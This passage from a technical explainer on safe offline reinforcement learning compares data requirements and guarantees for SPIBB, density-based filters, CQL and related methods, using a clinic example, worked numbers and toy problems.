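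All the bounds held in every run. If they had been exact at the 99% level, they would have failed in about 100 of the 10,000 runs. Some slack is inevitable, because the proofs must also cover much harder processes than this one. The test also does not quite match the theorem, because the returns come from one long trajectory and so are not independent.

DUIPI's bound is much tighter, but it relies on approximations. DUIPI treats the effect of small errors as linear, assumes that Q-values are normally distributed, and starts from a prior distribution over the transition probabilities. It also ignores correlations between errors. In the clinic, an error in the value of a crisis affects the estimates for both drugs given to unstable patients, but DUIPI treats the resulting errors in the two estimates as unrelated. Its inventors found that ignoring correlations mattered in a problem with 6 states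 and 2 actions but not in one with 18 states and 4 actions, which is little evidence for a general rule.

Scholl and colleagues also found that DUIPI sometimes chose actions that never occurred in the data, so they added a rule against this. DUIPI did poorly in a separate comparison on Wet Chicken, with settings tuned for performance, apparently because it estimated the variance badly. Its bound is therefore a good forecast in the table above, but not the same kind of guarantee as the others.

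### Splitting each transition into yes-or-no questions

Much of SPIBB's data requirement comes from the factor 2^|S|, which covers every possible set of next states. For Wet Chicken, this factor contributes 17.3 of the logarithm's total of 25.8, and its share grows with the number of states. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the factor by rewriting the process so that no action has more than two possible outcomes.

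Suppose that, on some drug, 60% of unstable patients become stable, 30% stay unstable and 10% enter a crisis. In the rewritten process, the patient first becomes stable with probability 0.6; otherwise, the process moves to an auxiliary state. From there, the patient stays unstable with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 or enters a crisis with probability 0.25. The overall probability of a crisis is still 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. Auxiliary states have no reward, no discounting and only one action, so every policy has the same value as in the original process.

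The recorded data split in the same way. If 100 patients had these outcomes, the first question has 100 answers and the second has 40. The rewriting adds no information, and a proof must show that errors along a chain of questions do not add up to more than the formula allows. The rewriting is only used to derive a better bound for the same algorithm, so nobody has to carry it out in practice.

A process with |S| states and |A| actions has fewer than |S|²|A| states after the change. Each pair now has only two outcomes, so 2² replaces 2^|S|, and the threshold becomes

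N∧ = 32 V_max² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) × log( 8|S|²|A|² / δ ).

The number of states now appears only inside the logarithm. With 4 actions, V_max = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the two formulas give these thresholds:

| States | Original threshold | Two-successor threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 million | 15 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million |

At 100 states, the requirement falls by a factor of about 5. Wienhöft and colleagues give a factor of 10 for around a hundred states, but their formulas produce that factor only at about 250 states. For very small processes with many actions, the original formula is better. For example, with 5 states and 4 actions, 2^|S| is only 32.

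### Sharper intervals for a single probability

When a transition has only two possible outcomes, estimating its probability is like estimating the bias of a coin, and there are better methods for this than Hoeffding's inequality. Wienhöft and colleagues start from a uniform prior over the unknown probability, update it with the observed counts to get a beta distribution, and use an interval that contains nearly all of that distribution. In the example with 100 states, this lowers the threshold from 21 million visits to about 16 million.

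A Bayesian interval of this kind contains the true transition probability with the stated probability on average over the prior, but not necessarily for every possible transition probability. Wienhöft, one of the same researchers, later avoided such intervals for this reason. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) argues that nothing justifies a particular prior for a general process. It recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is valid whatever the true probability is. This interval excludes a probability only if it would make the observed result, or a more extreme one, sufficiently unlikely.

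Such an interval saves much more data when the probability is near zero or one than when it is near one half. If an event never occurs in 1,000 trials, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval ends at 0.0037, while Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.043 and would need about 136,000 trials to reach 0.0037. The saving shrinks as the number of pairs grows, because each interval then gets a smaller share of δ. SPIBB gains little even when the probability is near zero or one, because N∧ depends only on the count and has to allow for a probability of one half.

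Meggendorfer and colleagues also use known structure in a process. If an action has only one possible outcome, that outcome has probability 1, so no data is needed to estimate it. Together, their changes cut the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude in statistical model checking, a field that uses simulations to verify properties such as the probability of reaching a goal.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer et al., 2026) uses confidence intervals that stay valid however often one looks at the data. Its method needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method, but this saving does not carry over to a fixed dataset because the algorithm has to choose which actions to sample next.

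Their argument still matters for a record that keeps growing. Suppose the clinic recomputes its bound every month and adopts the new policy as soon as the bound looks good enough. Each monthly bound may be valid on its own, but the clinic stops checking when chance has made a bound look good, so the error probability can exceed δ. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier work on statistical model checking of decision processes, where it invalidated the proofs of correctness.

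### Sharing data between pairs

Engelen and colleagues pool the visits of state-action pairs that behave alike, which leaves N∧ unchanged but makes it easier to reach. In their version of the grid world, every move goes in the intended direction with the same unknown probability p and in each of the other three directions with probability (1 − p)/3. The grid has 25 states and 4 actions, so a single estimate can draw on data from about 100 pairs. Pooling cut the data needed for a given performance by more than a factor of 100, both there and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors with 1,321 states but only nine unknown probabilities.

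The user has to know in advance which pairs share probabilities. If the clinic wrongly assumed that a drug works equally well in two groups of patients, pooling would produce a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Even when the assumption is right, an unlucky estimate affects many pairs at once. In three of the five test problems, the worst runs fell further below the old policy with pooling than without it. Raising N∧ from 200 to 1,000 reduced this effect in rock-paper-scissors.

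Engelen and colleagues also rule out some actions without using any data, provided the possible next states and the rewards are known. If the best possible outcome of one action is worse than the worst possible outcome of another, no optimal policy takes the first action. This too saved up to two orders of magnitude, but it had an effect in only two of the five problems. A more exact test, which compares the actions' values under every possible set of probabilities, was impractical. One solver took 6 hours to examine a single pair, and another stopped without an answer after 12.

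These savings concern how soon the policy improves, not whether the bound is informative. In rock-paper-scissors with δ = 0.05, the bound allows a loss of about 41 at N∧ = 200 and 19 at N∧ = 1,000. A win counts 1 and a loss −1. After the player has chosen rock, the opponent plays paper with probability 0.4 and rock and scissors with probability 0.3 each, so the best reply gains 0.1 per round on average and the worst loses 0.1. If the bias is equally strong after the other moves, the expected results of any two policies differ by only about 4 over the whole game. Engelen and colleagues point out that every observed loss stayed within the allowed range, but this would have been true of any policy.

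### How much of the requirement is unavoidable

Theorists have worked out how much data the best possible method needs when states and actions are finite. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a pessimistic learner that estimates the transition probabilities comes within ε of the best policy with a total number of rows of order

|S| C\* / ((1−γ)³ ε²),

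up to logarithmic factors, for rewards between 0 and 1. Here C\* is a version of the best policy's density ratio that caps its visits to any pair at 1/|S|. Earlier methods either needed more data or reached this rate only once the dataset was already enormous.

For the example with 100 states and 4 actions, the expression gives a far smaller data requirement than SPIBB's. With rewards between 0 and 1, V_max is 20, so a loss of a tenth of V_max is 2. If the data are spread evenly over the 400 state-action pairs, C\* is at most 4, and the expression gives about 800,000 rows in total, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bringing all 400 pairs up to SPIBB's threshold would take 40 billion rows, or about 8 billion with the two-successor formula. For the 10-state problem where Liu and colleagues' bound required 800 billion samples, the expression gives about 20,000.

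Most of the gap comes from SPIBB's proof, which needs an accurate estimate of every transition distribution. This adds a factor of |S| to the data requirement. For evenly spread data, SPIBB's total requirement grows with |S|²|A|/(1−γ)⁴, compared with |S||A|/(1−γ)³ for the best methods. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learner can be reliable "even when model estimation is completely off", since it only has to get the resulting values right.

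The same survey gives a matching lower bound. When ε is small enough, no method can succeed with fewer rows in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. Cutting the loss to a tenth therefore still requires a hundred times as much data, and long horizons still need a lot of data. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that such sharp results exist only for relatively basic settings.

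This theory does not give the clinic a certificate for its own dataset, because C\* depends on the best policy, which nobody knows beforehand, and the expression leaves out constants. The user can calculate SPIBB's guarantee, which holds however poorly the data cover the best policy. But the comparison shows that the millions of visits per pair result much more from the method of proof than from the difficulty of learning.

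### The thresholds that researchers use

In experiments, researchers treat N∧ as a setting to tune. When Scholl and colleagues chose the values that performed best, they arrived at 7 for SPIBB on Wet Chicken and 10 on randomly generated processes. Putting different thresholds into the formulas for Wet Chicken, again with V_max = 20 and δ = 0.05, gives these allowed losses:

| Threshold N∧ | Allowed loss, original bound | Allowed loss, two-successor bound |
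|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4,348 | 3,283 |
| 1,000 | 364 | 275 |
| 100,000 | 36 | 27 |
| 2,000,000 | 8.1 | 6.1 |

With V_max = 20, values lie between −20 and 20, so no two policies can differ in value by more than 40. The original bound is therefore uninformative until N∧ reaches about 83,000, and the two-successor bound until about 47,000. With N∧ tuned to 7, SPIBB improves on the old policy with modest amounts of data, but its theorem rules out no policy. The theorem is informative when N∧ is 2 million, but the algorithm then returns the old policy unless the dataset is extremely large.

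Wienhöft and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested their bounds. They chose a practical value of N∧, calculated the loss the original theorem allows at that value, and then found the smaller thresholds at which their own bounds allow the same loss. On the grid world, SPIBB with the beta-based threshold began to improve on the old policy with about half as much data. This shows the benefit of trusting pairs sooner, which any lower threshold would have brought, but not that the allowed loss was small enough to make the guarantee useful.

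The recent *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* continues this practice with thresholds of 3 and 7. It uses 3 for a maze game with about 118,000 states and 4 actions. For that game, at δ = 0.1, the original bound would allow a loss of about 19,000 V_max, and the two-successor bound would allow about 360 V_max.

The evidence that tuned versions are safe therefore comes from repeated simulations, such as the averages over the worst 1% of runs, rather than from the theorems. It applies to the simulated problems and to old policies like those tested. The tuning also relied on measuring each policy's true performance. A clinic with only its records cannot do that, so it would have to use a threshold tuned on other problems, which may not resemble its own.

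## What changes when the density has to be learned?

In continuous spaces, almost no state occurs twice, so nearly every visit count is 0 or 1 and a count threshold can't separate well-covered regions from sparse ones. Dividing the space into bins helps only if there are few dimensions. *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (Tumay, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 73 numbers per input to describe a patient on a heart pump (12 measurements at six points in time, plus the pump level). Splitting each number into just "high" and "low" would create about 10²² bins for 17,865 samples.

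When the density has to be learned, the learner must fit a model that assigns a density to every point, including points unlike any in the data. The guarantees then depend on the quality of this model and on the coordinates used to record the data, because changing the coordinates can change the densities, though not the counts of how often each point appears.

### A density depends on the coordinates

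Suppose a clinic records the width x of each wound, on a scale where the widths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The density of x is 1 everywhere, so every patient passes a threshold that requires a density of at least 1. A second clinic has the same patients but records y = x², a rough measure of area. The share of patients with y below some value t is √t, so the density of y is the derivative, 1/(2√y), which equals 1/(2x). This is at least 1 only if x is at most 0.5, so the same threshold now removes half the patients, although both records contain the same information.

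Of 10,000 patients, about 200 have a width between 0.89 and 0.91, which is a density of about 1. In the second record, the same patients' values run from 0.792 to 0.828. This range is 1.8 times as wide, so the density falls to about 0.56.

Density ratios do not change in this way. If the widths of a new policy's patients have density 2x, the ratio of that density to the data density at x = 0.9 is 1.8. In the second record, both densities are smaller by the same factor, so the ratio is still 1.8.

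A percentile threshold solves part of the problem, because switching from centimetres to metres multiplies every density by the same constant and leaves the ranking intact. Squaring the width, however, changes the ranking. The 2% of patients with the lowest density of y are those with the widest wounds, even though all patients have the same density of x. Le Lan and Dinh argued in 2021 that even a perfect density model cannot identify anomalies by itself, because of such changes of coordinates.

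The bound U also depends on the coordinates. Liu and colleagues need it only because they filter on the density instead of the ratio. In the example, the density of y grows without limit as y approaches 0, so U is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee, even if U is finite for the first clinic's record. Filtering on the ratio would also have the advantage that the behaviour policy always passes, because its ratio to its own data is 1. Liu and colleagues expect a policy improvement guarantee to follow from this.

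### Keeping the policy where actions are likely

SPOT, which Wu and colleagues proposed in 2022, restricts the policy with a variational autoencoder, the type of network that Liu and colleagues used for Hopper. The autoencoder compresses an action x into hidden variables z, and its training objective is a lower bound on the log density:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures how well the network can reconstruct x from z. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of the hidden variables for x is from their standard distribution. SPOT trains the policy to maximize the Q-value minus a penalty that grows as the bound falls. The gap between the bound and the true log density is unknown and can differ between actions, so a low value may mean that the action is rare or just that the bound is loose.

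Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Policy Optimization with Explicit Behavior Density for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a model that gives a density directly. Their method, CPED, solves

maximize E[Q(s,a)] subject to −log L(s,a) < ε,

where s comes from the data, a from the new policy, and L is the modelled density. The model is a flow, an invertible network f that turns data into simple noise. Its density is

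p(x) = p_noise(f(x)) × |det ∂f/∂x|.

The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x, so it makes the same kind of correction as the factor 1/(2x) for the wounds.

Zhang and colleagues train the flow partly by maximum likelihood and partly as a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network classifies data as real or generated. They combine the two because adversarial training alone can give poor likelihoods, while maximum likelihood is sensitive to a badly specified model.

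In practice, the boundary of the region is soft. CPED turns the constraint into a penalty whose weight falls in steps during training. The threshold is the average likelihood of the current batch, so some recorded actions usually lie outside the region. Since both SPOT and CPED are designed to model the behaviour policy, an action that is common in a very rare state can still look safe.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the true density and their estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, for classes of smooth functions used in place of the neural networks. They also prove that, with probability tending to one, the policy reaches the best value available within the behaviour policy's support. Neither result gives a tolerance ζ for a dataset of a given size.

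On nine D4RL datasets of simulated robots, with five random seeds each, CPED's scores total 791.7 and SPOT's total 773.0. On six maze datasets, CPED totals 376.8 and SPOT 359.6, but implicit Q-learning, which has no density model, totals 392.4. The comparison with SPOT doesn't show how much a better density model contributes, because CPED's changing penalty weight also improved its scores on most of the robot tasks.

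### Capping visits to unseen actions

Conservative density estimation (CDE) constrains the new policy's visits instead of its actions. Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Sparse Offline Datasets via Conservative Density Estimation*, search for the visits d(s,a) that

maximize Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) − α Σ μ(s,a) f(d(s,a)/μ(s,a)),

where f is a convex function that makes the second sum smallest when d equals μ. One constraint ensures that the visits are consistent with the transition probabilities. The other applies to actions that do not occur in the data:

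d(s,a) ≤ ε u(s,a),

where u is a chosen distribution over unseen pairs. The second constraint is necessary because a sum weighted by μ takes no account of pairs with a density of 0. Since u adds up to 1, all unseen pairs together can receive at most a share ε of the visits. With ε = 0.01, that is 1%.

Cen and colleagues describe this as bounding the density ratio without assuming concentrability. They compare d with a mixture that gives weight m to the data and 1 − m to u. On an unseen pair, the mixture has density (1 − m)u, so the ratio cannot exceed ε/(1 − m), or 0.1 for ε = 0.01 and m = 0.9. But the bound follows from adding u to the denominator, which gives no information about what unseen actions do. The bound also does not cover pairs that occur only once. In the clinic, one crisis patient received drug A, so that pair is in the data and only the α term discourages the policy from relying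 on it.

Cen and colleagues find the ratio without knowing μ. They learn a state value v and compute the advantage r + γE[v(s′)] − v(s), which measures how much an action's value exceeds the state's usual value. The optimal ratio is an increasing function of the advantage divided by α. For unseen actions, the learner caps the advantage. An action counts as unseen if it is at least a set distance from every recorded action in that state, and u is uniform over such actions. The distance threshold and the uniform distribution both make the method depend on coordinates again, because squaring a dose changes distances and makes a uniform distribution uneven.

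Cen and colleagues' main practical claim is that CDE kept its high returns on difficult D4RL tasks with only 1% of the trajectories, while the performance of other offline methods fell sharply.

### Penalising unfamiliar predictions in a simulator

Tumay and colleagues' method, GORMPO, first trains a simulator that predicts the next state ŝ′ and the reward r̂, and then trains a policy mostly on simulated transitions. A simulator can be badly wrong in unfamiliar regions, so GORMPO lowers the predicted reward there:

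r̃ = r̂ − λ tanh(max(τ − log p(ŝ′,a), 0)).

Here p is the joint density of the next state and the action, and τ is the first percentile of log densities on held-out data. The tanh term is 0.46 when the log density is 0.5 below τ and 0.995 when it is 3 below, and it never exceeds 1. This limit keeps the penalty comparable between density models, whose scales differ widely. On the medical test data, the average negative log-likelihood ranged from about 4 for a kernel estimate to about 30,000 for a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data step by step.

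The proof of their main theorem gives, for any comparison policy π_c,

ρ(π_c) − ρ(π̂) ≤ 2λJ(π_c) + (2λε_d + 2γcε_m + 2ε_r)/(1−γ).

Here J(π_c) is the discounted sum of the tanh terms that π_c would receive in the simulator if the density were exact, and c is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. The three errors concern the log density (ε_d), the part of the simulator's transition error that low density does not explain (ε_m), and the reward (ε_r). The limits must hold at every point, not just on average. The proof also sets λ to γcC, where C is a constant that measures how fast the simulator's error grows as the density penalty rises.

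The medical experiment shows how demanding this is. Rewards lie between −2 and 2 and γ is 0.99, so c is 200 and the expected discounted returns of any two policies differ by at most 400. The tuned λ was 0.2 for several of the density models, which corresponds to a C of about 0.001. Almost all of the simulator's error must then count as ε_m, which the bound multiplies by 39,600. If ε_m exceeds about 0.01, out of a possible 2, the bound is larger than 400 and guarantees nothing.

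Errors in the density matter less here because the tanh term lies between 0 and 1. A density error can therefore change that term by at most 1 and add at most 2 × 0.2/0.01 = 40 to the bound. This cap holds even though, as Tumay and colleagues concede, nobody can verify the limit ε_d, since the true density is unknown. It also holds when ε_d fails, which happens if the true density is 0 somewhere and the model's is not.

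Another problem is that the density covers only the action and the next state, so the model cannot distinguish between starting states that lead to the same next state after the same action. Tumay and colleagues mention this as a limitation. In the clinic, a simulator that learned from one lucky patient would predict that drug A turns a crisis into stability. Because most stable patients take drug A, "next state stable, drug A" is one of the most common combinations in the record, and GORMPO would apply no penalty to the prediction.

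For the medical test, Tumay and colleagues used data from 379 patients and evaluated the policies in another learned simulator, over 10 random seeds. The task was to lower the pump level while keeping the patient stable. No method was best on all three measures of stability, lowering the level at the right times, and avoiding abrupt changes. One version of GORMPO was best at lowering the level, but a competing method kept patients more stable.

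They also removed between 22% and 27.5% of the samples from three D4RL datasets and added GORMPO's penalty to MOBILE, a method that already penalizes disagreement between several simulators. The scores are averages over three seeds:

| Density model | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (MOBILE alone) | 104.0 | 95.2 | 116.0 |
| Variational autoencoder | 106.0 | 113.0 | 117.0 |
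| Flow (RealNVP) | 104.6 | 95.5 | 118.0 |
| Diffusion | 103.0 | 113.0 | 117.0 |
| Continuous flow (Neural ODE) | 104.8 | 112.9 | 49.2 |

The only large gains are on Hopper, and they could be partly luck, since there were three seeds and MOBILE by itself had a standard deviation of 24.5. The continuous flow made Walker much worse. On a standard, unthinned Hopper dataset, all three density models lowered MOBILE's score. As in the earlier tests of density filters, the tuning relied on running policies in the test environment.

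### When the density model is wrong

A density filter fails if its model assigns a high density to unfamiliar points. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigned a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs.

This can happen even without a modelling error. If each row consists of 73 independent, normally distributed numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where all of them are 0. The density there is about 7 × 10¹⁵ times that of a typical row, but rows with every number close to 0 practically never occur. Similarly, a patient who was exactly average in every respect would pass any density threshold, although the record contains nobody like that.

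Tumay and colleagues tested their density models by adding noise to recorded data and checking whether the models could distinguish the altered points from the originals. On the medical data, the continuous flow performed best, and most of the other models did nearly as well. On the robot data, the diffusion model gave familiar and unfamiliar points almost the same likelihood.

The diffusion model's penalty also failed in opposite ways. In the medical task it stayed at 0 throughout training, so the policy learned as if there were no filter. On Hopper it was close to its maximum, yet the policies did well. Tumay and colleagues suggest that the strong penalty may have kept the policy near the data. But a penalty does little to steer the policy toward familiar points if unfamiliar ones receive nearly the same penalty. Tumay and colleagues conclude that better detection generally leads to better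 policies, but on Hopper the flow was the best detector and brought almost no gain over MOBILE.

Random noise is also an easier test than training, because a learner that maximizes value among points with high modelled density tends to find points where the estimates of both value and density are too high. Taking the maximum over noisy Q-values similarly favours overestimates.

The usual theory of density estimation does not rule this out. Zhang and colleagues bound a KL divergence, which averages the error over the true data distribution. As with Bellman errors, the average can be small even when errors are large where the new policy goes. GORMPO's theorem requires a small error at every point, which a small average does not guarantee. Newer methods try to address this with exact likelihoods, limits on the penalty and comparisons between several models, but none of these shows whether the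 density is right at the points the new policy will visit.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) needs no density model. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the usual regression that lowers the values of actions the new policy favours and raises those of recorded actions:

minimize α × (E_π[Q(s,a)] − E_data[Q(s,a)]) + ½ E_data[(Q(s,a) − target)²].

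Both averages in the first term use the recorded states. With a separate table entry for each pair, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s,a) = target − α × (π(a|s)/μ(a|s) − 1).

The action probability μ(a|s) appears, although nobody has estimated it, because the squared error weights each state-action pair by how often it occurs. The error therefore does little to keep the value of an action from falling when that action is rare in its state.

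In the clinic's crises, the estimated values are 7.2 for drug A and 4.8 for drug B, and the doctors gave A with probability 0.1. If we hold the later values fixed, the penalized value is highest when the policy gives drug A with probability 0.1 + 0.108/α, where α is the penalty weight. When α is 0.12 or less, every crisis patient gets drug A. A larger α keeps the policy closer to the doctors' choices, so the share who get drug A falls to 21% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 10.

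The penalty does not depend on visit counts, so it is the same for moving stable patients to drug B as for moving crisis patients to drug A.

Visit counts do return in the safe policy improvement theorem. Let μ̂(a|s) be the estimated action probability and

D(s) = Σ π(a|s) × (π(a|s)/μ̂(a|s) − 1).

Theorem 3.6 of Kumar and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy loses no more than ζ compared with the estimated behaviour policy, where

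ζ = 2K × E[ √(|A|/N(s)) × √(D(s) + 1) ] − [ρ̂(π̂) − ρ̂(π̂_b)].

The average is over the new policy's visits in the process estimated from the data. N(s) is the number of visits to a state, and π̂_b is the estimated behaviour policy. K combines the constants for reward and transition errors, and it grows with 1/(1−γ)².

If the new policy always takes action a in state s, then D(s) + 1 is 1/μ̂(a|s), and the expression inside the average becomes √(|A|/N(s,a)). In the clinic, its value is 1.41 for drug A in a crisis, 0.47 for drug B in a crisis and 0.05 for drug B in stable patients. The theorem therefore gives different values for the two rare choices that receive the same penalty.

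The last bracket in ζ is the estimated improvement. It is at least α/(1−γ) times the average of D(s), because CQL maximizes ρ̂(π) minus this quantity, which acts as a penalty. The estimated behaviour policy has a penalty of 0, so the chosen policy's ρ̂ must be higher by at least the chosen policy's penalty.

A larger α brings the policy closer to the old one and lowers D(s), but the first term of ζ stays positive even when the policy is identical to the estimated old one and its loss is 0. The true behaviour policy may also be better than the estimated one, and Simão and colleagues needed an extra term to compare the two.

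Another theorem guarantees that, if α is large enough, the policy's learned value is no higher than its true value in any recorded state. The required α depends on the state with the fewest visits, so one rare state can force a strong penalty on all the others.

### From the table to the network

The CQL theorems apply to the tabular setting and assume that every action has a positive estimated probability in every recorded state. This assumption cannot hold when actions are continuous and each state has only one recorded action. Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to linear functions and to a simplified model of neural networks, in which each update is a single small gradient step. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

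The implemented algorithm differs from the theorem in other ways too. It replaces the new policy's average Q-value with log Σ exp Q(s,a), a smooth version of the maximum. An automatic rule adjusts α in the continuous tasks, while α is fixed in the Atari games, and neither approach calculates the α that the theorem requires. The policy also learns more slowly than the Q-values, because a related theorem assumes that the policy changes slowly.

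Kumar and colleagues checked whether the network's values were nevertheless too low, as intended. On three Hopper datasets, CQL's predictions averaged between 7 and 43 below the policy's actual return. The predictions of BEAR, an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the data, averaged between 4 and 1,399 too high. Taking the lowest of several Q-estimates gave predictions thousands to trillions too high. The CQL results support the lower bound on those datasets, but checking it required running the policies.

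In their robot tests, with four seeds, CQL helped most where the data came from a mixture of policies. On a Walker dataset that combined random and expert behaviour, it scored 91.1, while the next best method scored 2.7. When the data came from a single policy, CQL usually about matched the best competitor or beat it only slightly. On the nine robot datasets that Zhang and colleagues used in 2023, the newer methods SPOT and CPED scored well above CQL's total of 698.5.

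### Penalising rare states instead of rare actions

CQL's penalty does not depend on how rare a state is. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, penalize state values instead. In a table, each update gives

V(s) = target − α × (d(s)/μ(s) − 1),

where d is a chosen distribution over states. Suppose d follows a careless policy under which crises make up 10% of visits, compared with 0.1% in the record. The ratio is then 100, and each update lowers the value of a crisis by 99α. CQL would apply no penalty for reaching the crisis, only for an unusual choice of drug once there. The full density ratio is the product of the state ratio and the ratio of action probabilities, so each method penalizes one of its two factors.

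With a sufficiently large α, CQL underestimates the value of every recorded state, while Chen and colleagues prove only that their method underestimates values on average over d. This weaker requirement allows less pessimism in individual states. Their safe policy improvement theorem has the same form as CQL's, with a sampling-error term minus the estimated improvement.

The theorems require every state in d to occur in the data. In the practical algorithm, however, d consists of next states that a learned simulator predicts from recorded states. The algorithm is meant to lower the values of states just outside the data, which the theorems do not cover. Chen and colleagues limit the simulator to a single step so that its errors do not build up, and they report better results than CQL-type methods on D4RL's robot and robotic-hand tasks.

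An online learner can avoid much of this difficulty by collecting new data after every update. Deep SPI (2025) applies safe policy improvement online and limits each update to a neighbourhood of the current policy. The latest data then come from a policy close to the next one, which reduces the need to estimate how familiar a distant state is.

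## Does a high density show that an action is good?

A high visitation density means that we can estimate an action's value precisely from the data, but that value may be low. In the clinic, 6,300 rows are for stable patients on drug A. They give a precise estimate of the drug's results, good or bad, because precision depends mainly on the number of rows.

Actions with high density often have high value, since competent doctors choose good treatments more often than poor ones. But a mistake that doctors make habitually also has high density. A learner that favours common actions copies the old policy's choices, including the errors the learner was meant to correct.

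Sharma and colleagues built two small problems in which this matters. One is hard for the density filter, and the other is hard for CQL, which penalizes departures from the recorded action probabilities.

### A good action that leads to rare states

The learner starts the "forest" problem with a choice of three actions. The behaviour policy usually takes a middle road with a safe but mediocre result. Another action leads to many states that have good outcomes but each appear rarely in the data. The third leads to a similar set of states with bad outcomes.

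Suppose the record holds 10,000 trajectories with returns between 0 and 1. The middle road accounts for 9,000 of them and has an average return of 0.5. The good action accounts for 500, which spread over 100 forest states with about five visits each. Their average return is 0.9. By Hoeffding's inequality, the 95% margin of error for 500 independent returns is

√( log(2/0.05) / (2 × 500) ) ≈ 0.06.

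The good action is therefore worth at least 0.84 with high confidence, far more than the middle road.

A density filter with a threshold of ten rows does not detect this. The good action has 500 rows and passes, but the forest states that follow it do not, so the learner gives them all a value of 0 when it looks ahead. If the reward comes only at the end, the good action's filtered value is also 0, and the learner takes the middle road.

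Lowering the threshold brings back the problem the filter was meant to solve. Suppose each state in the bad forest offers five actions, the data contain one trial of each, and each trial succeeds with probability 0.2. The probability that at least one of the five succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, so a learner that takes the maximum values the bad forest at about 0.67 on average instead of 0.2. If the good action were unavailable, it would choose the bad forest over the middle road.

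We can judge the action from the average of the 500 returns, without an accurate value for any single forest state. This average estimates the action's Q-value under the behaviour policy, which is the expected return when the learner takes the action and the old policy chooses every action afterwards. SPIBB can use the same information because it copies the old policy in the rare states instead of giving them a value of 0.

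Liu and colleagues' filtered Q-iteration had a poor 5%-CVaR on the forest problem in Sharma and colleagues' simulations, even with relatively large datasets. The forest problem is artificial, but describing states in detail has a similar effect. The more measurements a clinic records for each patient, the fewer patients share a state, even if thousands received the same treatment.

### A common action that is only mediocre

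The other problem has ten actions. The behaviour policy usually takes a mediocre one and takes the best one less often. The remaining eight are very bad on average, but this is hard to see in the data.

Suppose the dataset has 2,000 rows for a single state, including 20 trials of each of eight bad actions. Each bad action gives a reward of 1 in 95% of trials and −40 in the rest, so its true average is −1.05. The chance that all 20 trials of a bad action give a reward of 1 is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so about three of the eight will look perfect in the data.

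| Action | Rows | Average in the data | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 1,740 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 100 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Three lucky bad actions | 20 each | 1 | −1.05 |
| Five other bad actions | 20 each | −1.05 | −1.05 |

With a single state, CQL's policy can be calculated exactly. It maximizes the estimated return minus α times the penalty D(s) from the theorem of Kumar and colleagues:

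| Penalty weight α | Mediocre | Good | Bad | True average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 5% | 8% | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 90% | 6% | 4% | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 8% | 6% | 0.43 |
| 0.05 | 64% | 19% | 17% | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 44% | 56% | −0.24 |

No α gives more than about 0.46, which is slightly better than the behaviour policy's 0.39. But always taking the mediocre action would give 0.5, and always taking the good action would give 0.8. A strong penalty keeps the policy on the mediocre action, and a penalty weak enough to let it choose the good action also lets it choose the lucky ones.

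A count threshold of 50 separates the good action from the bad ones, since the good action has 100 rows and each bad one has 20. SPIBB with this threshold would take the good action 92% of the time and bad actions 8% of the time, the same 8% as the behaviour policy, for an average of about 0.65. In Sharma and colleagues' version of the problem, neither CQL nor SPIBB consistently learned a safe policy.

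The difficulty depends on the amount of data. With ten times as many rows, each bad action would have 200 trials, and it would be extremely unlikely for all 200 to avoid a disaster. CQL with a small α would then choose the good action.

### Data that vary more in some states than in others

A single penalty weight causes problems even without lucky actions. *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of driving. Nearly everyone stops at a red light, but drivers merge onto a highway in many ways, some dangerous. A learner should copy the drivers closely at the light but choose among their ways of merging, so it needs a different penalty weight in each situation.

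The test is a maze with narrow hallways and wide rooms. In the hallways, the recorded policy always moves towards the goal. In the rooms, it moves away from the exit about 80% of the time, which leaves about 5% for each of the other four actions. A policy that always takes the correct action in a room therefore has a penalty of D(s) = 1/0.05 − 1 = 19. Weighted by α = 0.05, this penalty is 0.95 for each such step, nearly as large as the only reward, which is 1 at the goal.

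CQL did not reach the goal at any α that Singh and colleagues tried. They explain that strong penalties made it copy the wandering in the rooms, while weak ones let it hit the hallway walls.

They measure this unevenness by

C_diff = E[ ( √(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)) )² ],

where s₁ and s₂ are two states drawn from the new policy's visits. D is a measure of how far the new policy departs from the old one in a state. If all states are equally common and the policy departs equally in each, C_diff is 0 no matter how large the departure is.

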